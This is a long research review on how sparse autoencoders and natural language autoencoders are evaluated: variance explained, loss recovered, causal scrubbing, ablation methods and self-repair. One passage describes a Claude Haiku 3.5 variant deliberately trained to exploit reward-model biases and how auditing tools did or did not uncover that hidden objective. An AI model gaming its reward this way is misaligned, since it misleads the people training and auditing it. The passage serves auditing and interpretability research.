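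Most of those 50 were what Delisle and Tan call tiles, features that point partly along PC1 and jointly rebuild it. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features. The SAEs could use up to 64 features per token, with no penalty for how strongly each one was active. A single feature pointing straight along PC1 was therefore no better than several that pointed mostly in other directions, provided the parts not along PC1 cancelled. Many combinations work equally well, and each training run can learn a different one.

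The cancellation also makes tiles look more important than they are. Suppose the PC1 component of an activation has size 1, and two features rebuild it from opposite sides, each at 80° to PC1. Each feature then needs an activation of 1/(2 cos 80°), or about 2.9. Zeroing both features leaves an error of size 1, but zeroing only one leaves an error of about 2.9, because nothing cancels the other's sideways part. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top-50 feature. In four of the affected models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, that reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

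In the two Gemma models, the first principal component explained only 70–78% of the variance, and 87–92% of the 50 most important features recurred, well above the rate for the whole dictionary. Llama-3.1-8B was in between, with about 40% of its top 50 features recurring. Its massive activations occur almost entirely at the start of the text, so its tiles affect few predictions.

### Removing PC1 before training

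To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction before it goes into the language model. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. Content error fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the other models. Part of the gain probably comes from freeing features to represent other content, because on tokens with massive activations an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features on PC1.

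Researchers with an existing SAE can leave features aligned with PC1 out of the ranking. This worked about as well for recurrence and gave more useful features. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. They never succeeded with the original ranking, but once the aligned features were left out, they succeeded in 9% of cases in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

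The problem doesn't affect all SAEs equally. SAEs trained with a penalty on the total strength of their activations had stable top features in every model, because a feature pointing along PC1 reconstructs it with the least activation. The reported fidelity of many published SAEs is also nearly right. In the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 collections, content FVU was typically 2–5% higher than total FVU. It was about twice total FVU in Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times total FVU in Qwen Scope. But the Qwen Scope team had excluded extreme activations from training, and when Delisle and Tan also excluded them from the test, the difference nearly disappeared in the early and middle layers.

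Removing PC1 also changes the evidence for the averaging claim. Delisle and Tan ran a detection test, with one language model writing the descriptions and another acting as judge. For one SAE of each kind per model, they scored the 100 features with the largest ablation effects and 100 random ones. These are average AUROCs, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Model | Ordinary SAE: most important | Ordinary SAE: random | PC1 removed: most important | PC1 removed: random |
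|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 | 0.753 | 0.727 | 0.757 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 | 0.789 | 0.722 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.742 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.761 | 0.833 | 0.768 | 0.801 |

In the first three models, the important features of an ordinary SAE were much harder to explain than random ones, which is the negative relationship the averaging claim requires. Most of that gap disappeared with PC1. The remaining gap was small and mostly in the same direction. Across all eight models tested, the important features scored up to 0.10 lower than random ones. When the two language models swapped roles, the difference ranged from 0.01 higher to 0.08 lower.

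This is a more direct test than Munigety's comparison of ten selective features, and it gives the averaging claim modest support. Even if the top 100 features carried all the importance, an importance-weighted mean would be at most about 0.1 below the plain mean. An ablation study that ignored massive activations could have reported a gap nearly three times as large.

### Does the model use what the SAE misses?

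Removing PC1 corrects the weight of one direction, but the remaining directions still count in proportion to their variance. This matters because the model uses some of what the SAE misses. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing PC1 before training raised variance explained only from 99.963% to 99.976%, but the increase in loss from inserting the reconstruction into the model fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065.

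In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split an SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the original activation can predict and a part that it can't. When they added each part back to the reconstruction in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the part's size, with perhaps a slightly larger fall for the predictable part.

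That result is evidence against treating SAE error as harmless noise, but also against a strong form of the weighting claim. If large portions of the error raise the loss in proportion to their size, squared error is a reasonable guide to their effect on ordinary text. Giving every direction the same weight isn't clearly better. Delisle and Tan tried whitening, which rescales activations so that directions have roughly equal variance before the SAE is trained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut content error by 39% and lowered the loss when the reconstruction was inserted. In GPT-2, it cut content error by less than 2% and slightly raised the loss. Training an SAE on the model's output avoids choosing weights by variance.

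An average over ordinary text can still hide the loss of a rare concept. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The training data included invented documents about an academic study of 52 such biases. An SAE trained only on generic text had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias, which connects them and was the cause auditors needed to find. In earlier work, auditing agents had found the cause with an SAE trained on the model's own data, but not with one whose data left out the invented documents.

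Variance explained also covers the whole dictionary, including features that no one has interpreted. Munigety's SAE explained 99.7% of the variance on the name-completion task, but the fifteen features that tracked particular names explained only 31%. With all fifteen ablated, the model still answered 98% of the test prompts correctly. The 99.7% measures how well the SAE reproduces the activations, and a researcher who could explain only the name features would understand much less.

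### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the SAE's dictionary with English text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description four or five short passages long. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector that should match the original activation.

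They first train both parts on summaries that Claude writes of the text behind each activation. They then train the reconstructor to reduce its squared error, and use reinforcement learning to train the verbaliser with

reward = −‖activation − reconstruction‖²

A penalty keeps the writing close to its initial style. They also scale every activation to length 1, so a token can't dominate the reward just because its activation is large. The directions in which the scaled activations vary most still count most. Variance explained is typically 30–40% after the summaries and reached 60–80% in the NLAs they evaluated.

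A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can produce descriptions that reconstruct an activation well but make false claims about the text. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, the NLA named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The Claude Opus 4.6 NLA explained 61% of the variance. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of its claims about themes held up, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

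The reward may explain this. The activation probably changes a lot depending on whether a passage is about Korean history, but may change only a little depending on which king it mentions. If so, a description with the right dynasty and the wrong king would receive nearly the full reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims hurt more when they were related to the text. So a false claim can help reconstruction if its theme is right, though both patterns were noisy.

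Zhang and Turner tested whether an NLA can earn a high reward with false explanations. They trained one NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and began another's training with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although a judge accepted 7.6% of the first NLA's claims and only 0.7% of the second's. Even the false summaries almost always quoted the text's last word correctly, and the passage about the last token accounts for most of the reconstruction. An NLA whose training began with that passage alone reached 67%. Much of the reward therefore seems to come from identifying the current token, which is also what many easily explained SAE features do.

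The evidence is mixed on whether this training makes false claims more common. In Anthropic's NLAs, the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They found that variance explained correlated at 0.78 to 0.96 with an index of false claims and poor writing. Both tended to rise during training, so the correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes false claims.

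Lek and colleagues also changed the reward, which is a better test. They pointed out that squared error does not reward some kinds of information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, so the best single guess is no more accurate than it was without the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help a model remove the noise, as "horizontal" does.

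| Model | False or unsupported claims, squared-error reward | False or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text, so the reward probably contributes to false claims. This result doesn't isolate the effect of weighting by variance, because Flow-NLA also rescales each coordinate of the activations before measuring error. Most claims were unsupported under either reward.

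Details may also be harder to get right under any reward. A theme can be stated correctly in many ways, while a detail such as a king's name has only one correct answer, which the activation at a single token may not contain. A direct test would measure accuracy on themes and details before and after reconstruction training, and how much true claims of each kind improve the reconstruction. Without that test, variance weighting is a plausible partial explanation for the difference in accuracy between themes and details.

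In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object more broadly that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, which a false description can do if the reconstructor has learned which activation goes with it. But a description containing false claims can still be useful. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a monitor can tell the right account of an activation from wrong ones if the description's true claims are the ones that distinguish those accounts. Consistent with this, Lek and colleagues found that a judge using only descriptions from Anthropic's four open-model NLAs picked the text's real continuation out of ten options 97–99% of the time, although 76–93% of the claims were false or unsupported.

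Like the SAE, an NLA was trained on reconstruction using only generic text, but it found the rare concept that the SAE had missed in the altered Claude Haiku 3.5. Its descriptions referred to known reward-model biases and sometimes named the invented study. An NLA on a later layer mentioned specific biases without the general concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had initialised the NLA from the altered model, so its weights already contained the concept, whereas the SAE had to learn its whole dictionary from text in which the concept hardly appeared.

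## What can a high "loss recovered" score hide?

Unlike variance explained, loss recovered depends on how well the model predicts text with the reconstruction in place. The loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In natural-log units, called nats, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Researchers average this over a large sample of text and calculate

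loss recovered = (loss with activations deleted − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with activations deleted − original loss)

If the original loss is 3.0, deletion raises it to 11.0 and the reconstruction gives 3.2, the score is 7.8/8.0, or 97.5%.

### The baseline

Deleting usually means setting the activations to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the score so that an SAE whose output is always zero gets 0% and a perfect one gets 100%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and the benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) use the same zero baseline.

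Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, including which token it is reading. The resulting loss of 11.0 is about what uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens would give (10.8), so a reconstruction that preserves even a little basic information will score well. An SAE that left the loss at 3.4 would raise it twice as much as the one in the example and still score 95%.

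*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the activations with their average instead of zeros. Zeros can push a model into states it never normally enters, which inflates the baseline loss. The average also already contains whatever is common to most tokens, so reproducing it doesn't raise an SAE's score. If this baseline gave a loss of 7.0, the two SAEs would score 95% and 90%. Changing the baseline for both SAEs can't change their order, but scores from papers with different baselines aren't comparable.

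Averaging can also badly damage a model. Holding only the first principal component at its average damages Qwen-2.5-7B so much that an ordinary SAE would still recover 98% of the loss relative to that baseline.

Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the increase in loss itself. Delisle and Tan did this for nine models. With ordinary SAEs, the increase ranged from 0.08 nats in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 in Pythia-6.9B. An increase of 0.24 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the right token by about 21%, but it doesn't measure how much ability the model has lost.

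### Remaining loss as training compute

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed converting the loss with an SAE inserted into the compute needed to train an intact language model to the same loss. Their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and read one late layer of GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss against the zero baseline. But with that SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

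Both figures can be true because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose that, in the range that matters, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2. The example then gives:

| Loss with reconstruction | Recovered, zero baseline (11.0) | Recovered, average baseline (7.0) | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.2 | 97.5% | 95% | 10% |
| 3.4 | 95% | 90% | 1% |
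| 3.6 | 92.5% | 85% | 0.1% |

Delisle and Tan report losses that allow a similar comparison between real models. Without an SAE, Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 2.97 and Pythia-1.4B had 3.19. With an ordinary SAE inserted at one layer, the larger model's loss rose to 3.20, slightly worse than that of the intact model about a fifth of its size. If zeroing that layer had raised the loss to 11, the SAE would have had a loss recovered score of 97%. Gemma-2-9B did better, keeping 64% of its lead over Gemma-2-2B.

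Compute-equivalent loss requires a family of models trained with different amounts of compute, which few outside researchers have for a leading model. It also matches models only on average loss. A large model with a damaged layer may still solve problems that no small model can, while doing worse on easy text.

A low remaining loss also doesn't mean that anyone has explained the layer. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct activations perfectly by giving each possible activation its own feature, which would reveal no structure. *SAEBench* therefore treats the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

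### Averaging over tokens

Overall loss recovered is a weighted average of the loss recovered on each kind of token:

overall loss recovered = Σ (group's share of the total damage from deletion) × (loss recovered on that group)

A group's share depends on how common its tokens are and how much deletion hurts the model's predictions of them. Predictable tokens count for more because they are more common and deletion raises their loss more. If deletion raises the loss to 11, the increase is almost 11 for a token the model had given a 95% probability (a loss of 0.05), but only 6.4 for a token it had given 1% (a loss of 4.6).

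Suppose some behaviour affects one token in 10,000, and deletion raises the loss on those tokens by an average amount. If an SAE lost the behaviour completely, recovering 0% on those tokens, its overall score would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points, whether the behaviour was trivial or dangerous.

Loss recovered already weights by a kind of importance, though it weights tokens rather than features. Grammar and common phrases get most of the credit because the model's average loss depends on them most. But average loss on ordinary text gives little weight to the abilities that distinguish a strong model from a weak one. That is a more accurate criticism of this metric than saying it rewards *unimportant* parts.

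Some evidence suggests that SAEs handle rare tokens worse. Dooms and Wilhelm tested tokens presented alone in three layers of GPT-2 small and found that more common tokens had smaller reconstruction error in all three. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) looked at which tokens get their own feature in that model's first layer. Tokens outside the 10,000 most common make up about 80% of the vocabulary but accounted for only 27.8% of single-token features. They made up 52.9% of the tokens associated with features that respond to several unrelated things, so rare tokens seem to share a feature more often.

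Neither result measures how much worse the model predicts rare tokens when the reconstruction is inserted. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) does measure the change in loss on rare tokens separately, but it does so when ablating neurons, to find those with an unusually large influence on that loss. It leaves out the very rarest tokens, which behaved inconsistently. Splitting the loss by token type for an SAE would take almost no extra compute, since researchers already calculate the loss on every token before averaging it.

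### Causal scrubbing

A sparse autoencoder can get a high "loss recovered" score even if no one has interpreted its features. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to measure how much of its performance a model would keep if a stated explanation were true.

The researcher writes the explanation as a simple program and says which part of the network carries out each step. For example, the hypothesis for a network that receives three numbers might be that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and part D checks whether either condition holds. The researcher can replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get their activations from random inputs. The algorithm works back from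 the output and makes both kinds of swap throughout the network at once. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay the same.

The score is again a percentage of loss recovered, but with a different zero point. The untouched model's loss scores 100%, and its loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs scores 0%.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis named three attention heads and what each one checks. The score was 88% when the hypothesis also explained how two of the heads do their checks, 84% when it instead explained how the third does, and 72% when it explained all three. More detailed hypotheses tend to score lower because they permit more swaps. A hypothesis that everything matters permits no swaps, so it scores 100% but explains nothing. A high score is therefore informative only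 alongside how detailed the hypothesis was.

Even 72% is less impressive than it sounds. The scrubbed network's loss was about 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 a program would get by ignoring its input and always giving a 26% chance of "balanced", the actual share of balanced strings. The score was high because the baseline was extremely poor. The untouched network was almost always right and very confident, so shuffling the answers made it confidently wrong.

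The other test concerned induction heads, attention heads that are supposed to continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is A, they should predict B. In a two-layer model, on text where this rule should often help, this simple account recovered 35%. Because the score was low, the researchers looked for what the account left out. When they let the heads match three tokens in a row instead of one and allowed information to flow along several additional paths, the score rose to 86%.

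A false hypothesis can score near 100%, because increases in loss on some inputs can cancel decreases on others. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on half its inputs and 3 on the rest, and scrubbing swaps the two losses. The average is 2 before and after, so the score is 100%, yet the scrubbed model behaves differently on every input. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on synthetic examples with known answers. The method identified true hypotheses and could measure how wrong others were, but some false ones passed because their errors cancelled.

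Redwood Research describes how this could happen in a real model. Some parts of the model suppress a rule of thumb on inputs where it would mislead. If the test data contain only inputs where the rule works, those parts only hurt performance, so a hypothesis that ignores them makes the scrubbed model look better. That improvement can hide the harm from leaving out something useful. Comparing losses one input at a time would reveal this in many cases. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add the details to the hypothesis that change the result most.

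### The 2023 dispute over what explanations were worth

ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, argued over how good the field's explanations were by measures like these. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris had both worked on causal scrubbing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defended the field, with reservations.

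Shlegeris guessed that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of induction heads. Nanda thought this far too low and asked how well code that performs strict induction would do in place of the heads, with average activations as the baseline. Shlegeris said it would do much better, perhaps 10–20%, and Greenblatt agreed that this range fitted their scrubbing results. Shlegeris's estimates for the same explanation differed more than tenfold depending on the measure.

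Shlegeris mainly objected to the baseline. He said GPT-2 small is already "most of the way" to GPT-4 when measured from average activations. An explanation could therefore score very well without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable. Nanda suggested instead measuring the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that an explanation recovers, similar to the Pythia and Gemma comparisons above. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the number and leaves open how high it has to be. That is true, but the rescaled number can make a failure visible. The Pythia SAE would score below zero because the larger model lost its whole lead.

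Nanda's best example of a well-explained part was an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying of earlier words. The explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect on the loss, and a more specific version accounted for 30–40%. Shlegeris didn't consider 30–40% a complete explanation, and thought the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability".

Greenblatt put the threshold for large models at about 99%. By his rough arithmetic, which he said he should double-check, an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text would perform no better than GPT-3.5. His baseline was prediction from the frequencies of single tokens or pairs, which is much harder to beat than zeroed activations. The result that Gao and colleagues published the next year is consistent with this, since a score of 98.2% against the easier, zeroed-activation baseline already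 corresponded to a tenfold loss of compute.

Nanda called the argument compelling but doubted that explanations need to reach 99%. He expected most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to come from a few places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right, rather than from slightly better predictions everywhere. If so, an explanation could lose a lot of average performance and still cover what matters. He also argued that some of the missing performance comes from clumsy ablations, which put the model in unusual states. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume this, since the explanation might instead be wrong in important ways.

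They did identify a test, in which researchers would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one and try to explain enough to recover 80% of the difference. Both critics expected the attempt to fail. Nanda thought a large enough part of the network would reach 80%, but that it was unclear whether a small part could. Shlegeris added that someone must also describe correctly what the small part does.

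Commenters disagreed about the threshold too. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the copy-suppression study, argued that performance on all text is irrelevant if researchers judge SAEs by how well they explain particular tasks. Greenblatt accepted that explaining 80% of GPT-4's success on a task where GPT-3.5 does half as well would show something new, but expected this to be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text. Rohin Shah wrote that existing methods could reach 99% only by including a large fraction of the model, though he wasn't convinced that useful work requires 99%. John Wentworth thought 99% was a reasonable everyday standard and that methods fell short of it because they were primitive.

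*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* did not settle the matter, and its participants' later views diverged. One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing had already written that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret its percentages. They would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but they couldn't tell whether the lower scores meant "good enough" or nearly useless. Shlegeris went further in a January 2024 review of the method. He still thought the metric was the most reasonable one available, but he now considered faithful explanations of realistic models infeasible and wished his team had never tried to produce them. A commenter replied that the method had worked decently on many very small models, and that an explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

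By July 2025, when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many.

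## Can ablation tell which parts of a network are important?

To weight a score by importance, researchers have to measure how important each unit is. They nearly always do this with ablation, or with an estimate of its result that takes less compute. The measurement depends on what they replace the unit with and on whether other units can perform the same function. If ablation gives the wrong importance for the units that are hardest to explain, a weighted score could be as misleading as an unweighted one.

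### Choosing a replacement value

To ablate a unit in a trained network, a researcher has to replace its output with something else, because later layers still need an input there. Ablation measures something slightly different with each common replacement.

| Replacement | What the damage measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Loss of everything the unit adds, including any constant part | The unit may never be at zero in normal use |
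| Mean | Loss of the unit's variation between inputs | The mean may fall between the values the unit actually takes |
| Resample (value from a random other input) | Effect of information about the wrong input | The value can contradict the rest of the network |
| Counterfactual (value from a matched input) | Effect of one chosen difference between inputs | It needs matched pairs and leaves shared information in place |
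| Optimal constant | Loss under the least harmful fixed value | Even the best constant may add some false information |

For example, suppose a unit is always at 10 on questions and 2 on statements, and the two are equally common. Setting the unit to zero or to its mean of 6 gives it a value it never takes. Resampling gives it a realistic value, but half the time later layers receive the signal for a question along with the words of a statement, or the reverse.

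Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from ablating a unit into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the unit carried about the input, and it is the only part of the damage that shows the unit was useful. Spoofing is the harm done by false information in the replacement value, which can make the network process the input as a different one or put it in a state that never occurred in training.

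To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that changes the model's outputs least on average. A random replacement drawn independently of the input can't change them less, because its average effect is an average over the effects of constants, and each constant changes the outputs at least as much as the best one.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the same name-completion task as Munigety. For the median attention head or layer of neurons, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. The optimal constant contains no more information about the input than the other replacements do, so most of the damage from the usual methods was spoofing.

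Spoofing changes the order in which units rank by importance, so it can affect a weighted score. Inflating every unit's importance by the same factor wouldn't, because the score divides by total importance. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and for resampling, and 0.91 for the optimal constant. Counterfactual ablation isn't a perfect standard, but zero ablation clearly ranked the parts differently from the other methods. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also finds that results depend on such details, and recommends taking replacement values from prompts similar to those the model normally sees.

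Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe the problem on a single scale. They studied neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing it with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Suppose the neuron is at 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(1 − 3) = −2, which is twice the signal for "false" that the false statement produces. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives +2, which doubles the correct signal. Zeroing would harm one judgement and help the other, whereas setting the neuron to 2 would remove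 the signal from both.

### Estimating ablation from gradients

Exact ablation needs a separate run for every unit on every input, which takes a lot of compute for a dictionary of a million features. A gradient measures how fast the output changes with a small change in an activation, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all units. Multiplying a unit's gradient by the difference between its replacement value and its actual value estimates the effect of the replacement. Researchers call this attribution patching when the replacement comes from a contrasting input. The exact version is called activation patching, another name for counterfactual ablation.

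The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with a unit's activation. If the output instead rises and then levels off, the gradient on the level part is zero, even though removing the unit would lower the output.

In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) compared ablation with several measures that need less computation, using an image classifier and a network that detected sentiment in reviews. Gradient times activation correlated with the ablation effects at 0.92 and 0.99. Activation alone correlated at only 0.07 and 0.19, partly because activations in these networks are never negative, while their effects can be positive or negative. Filtering units by how strongly they activate may therefore be a poor way to keep the important ones.

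Dhamdhere and colleagues caution that the high correlations are partly an artefact, because ablating one unit at a time is much like taking a gradient. They prefer their own measure, conductance, which adds up a unit's gradients as the input changes gradually from blank to real, and so captures the effect of a unit whose output has levelled off. Conductance had correlations of 0.79 and 0.88 with ablation.

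Agreement is much less reliable in language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that gradient estimates for connections between parts explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

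| Task | Combinations tested | Error of gradient estimate | Error after best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 5 | 15–22% | 3–18% |
| Choosing a larger number | 4 | 7–44% | 1–23% |
| Recalling a fact | 5 | 42–69% | 32–64% |

The researchers' correction accounts for curvature in the network's response. It helped least on factual recall, where the estimates were worst. To alter the prompts, they swapped one name for another in the names task but inserted a random token in the other two tasks, which may account for some of the larger errors.

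These errors can change which parts look important. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th.

Using more prompts doesn't necessarily make attribution patching more accurate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four parts of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, and that the estimates for these parts tended to be wrong in the same direction on different prompts. Measuring effects exactly on some prompts and using the results to correct the estimates for the rest cut the error in average effects on factual recall by 75–79% in two larger models.

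Other estimates can do much better. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from a method that treats some of the network's nonlinear steps as constants. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's neuron layers on the name task, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956. But an estimate's accuracy can vary widely between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation between attribution and activation patching of 0.946 in one robot-control model and 0.089 in another. Researchers who weight features by a gradient estimate should therefore check it by actually ablating a random sample of those features in the model they are describing.

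### Self-repair

Even an exact ablation measures the network after later layers have responded to the change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this response in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with the other layers held fixed. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers resample the layer's output and let later layers respond.

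Ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and could also disrupt later layers, so McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was ablated, which they called the Hydra effect. Late layers of neurons, which normally lowered the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

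These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly added 1.0 to the logit would therefore seem to contribute only about 0.3 when ablated. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, can't be the cause, because this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads, on general text and in several model families. They define it as

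self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair was common among heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of this compensation is a side effect of normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head often shrinks this divisor, which makes everything left in the stream larger. If the divisor falls by about 2% and the correct token's logit was 15, the logit rises by roughly 0.3, enough to offset most of a direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. How often the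 divisor falls can depend on what replaces the head's output. For one head, zero ablation always reduced the divisor on the tokens they examined, while resampling did so 91% of the time.

Another cause is erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts 0.7 of whatever the head adds. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.3, which correctly measures its net contribution. Ablation can understate a head's contribution, however, if a backup head becomes active only when the first is gone. The first head might have supplied the whole 1.0, but ablating it would lower the logit by less because the backup would replace some or all of that contribution. Ablating the backup alone would have no effect.

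Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is mostly the first kind. In four language models, they gradually varied the strength of their intervention on the one or two neurons most responsible for true-or-false judgements, and measured how much 81 neurons and other directions downstream contributed. The contribution of a backup that switches on after a loss should stay constant at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions of 68 of the 81 changed roughly in proportion to the change in intervention strength, and 52 of those 68 opposed the main neurons even before any intervention. But they had selected the 81 for their links to words about truth, and they tested only one task.

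Self-repair in GPT-2 small's name-completion task seems to involve more than erasure. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it to two heads that normally suppress the answer, and describes other heads that compensate by a different mechanism. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied three heads that copy the right name to the output and eight known backups. Removing the three changed the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

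To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The method worked only when they removed the right heads first. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage.

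It's unclear whether these backup heads are completely idle before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit were already opposing the main signal. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads also copy names in more general text, so ablating them on a wider range of inputs might reveal some of their importance.

Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about using ablation to decide which parts belong in a circuit. Some heads matter so much more than others that they will usually still stand out when self-repair hides part of their effect. But a weighted score depends on the size of each effect. If self-repair hides 70% of one head's effect and none of another's, their relative weights are wrong by a factor of more than three.

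### Two units that can replace each other

Redundancy can reduce a unit's measured importance to zero. Suppose a network gives the right answer as long as unit A or unit B is working. Removing both makes the answer wrong, but removing only one has no effect, so ablating units one at a time gives each an importance of 0.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit differently. Start with no units, add them one at a time, and record how much each improves the result when it arrives. A unit's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders. For n units, and with v(S) as the network's performance when only the units in set S are working, it is

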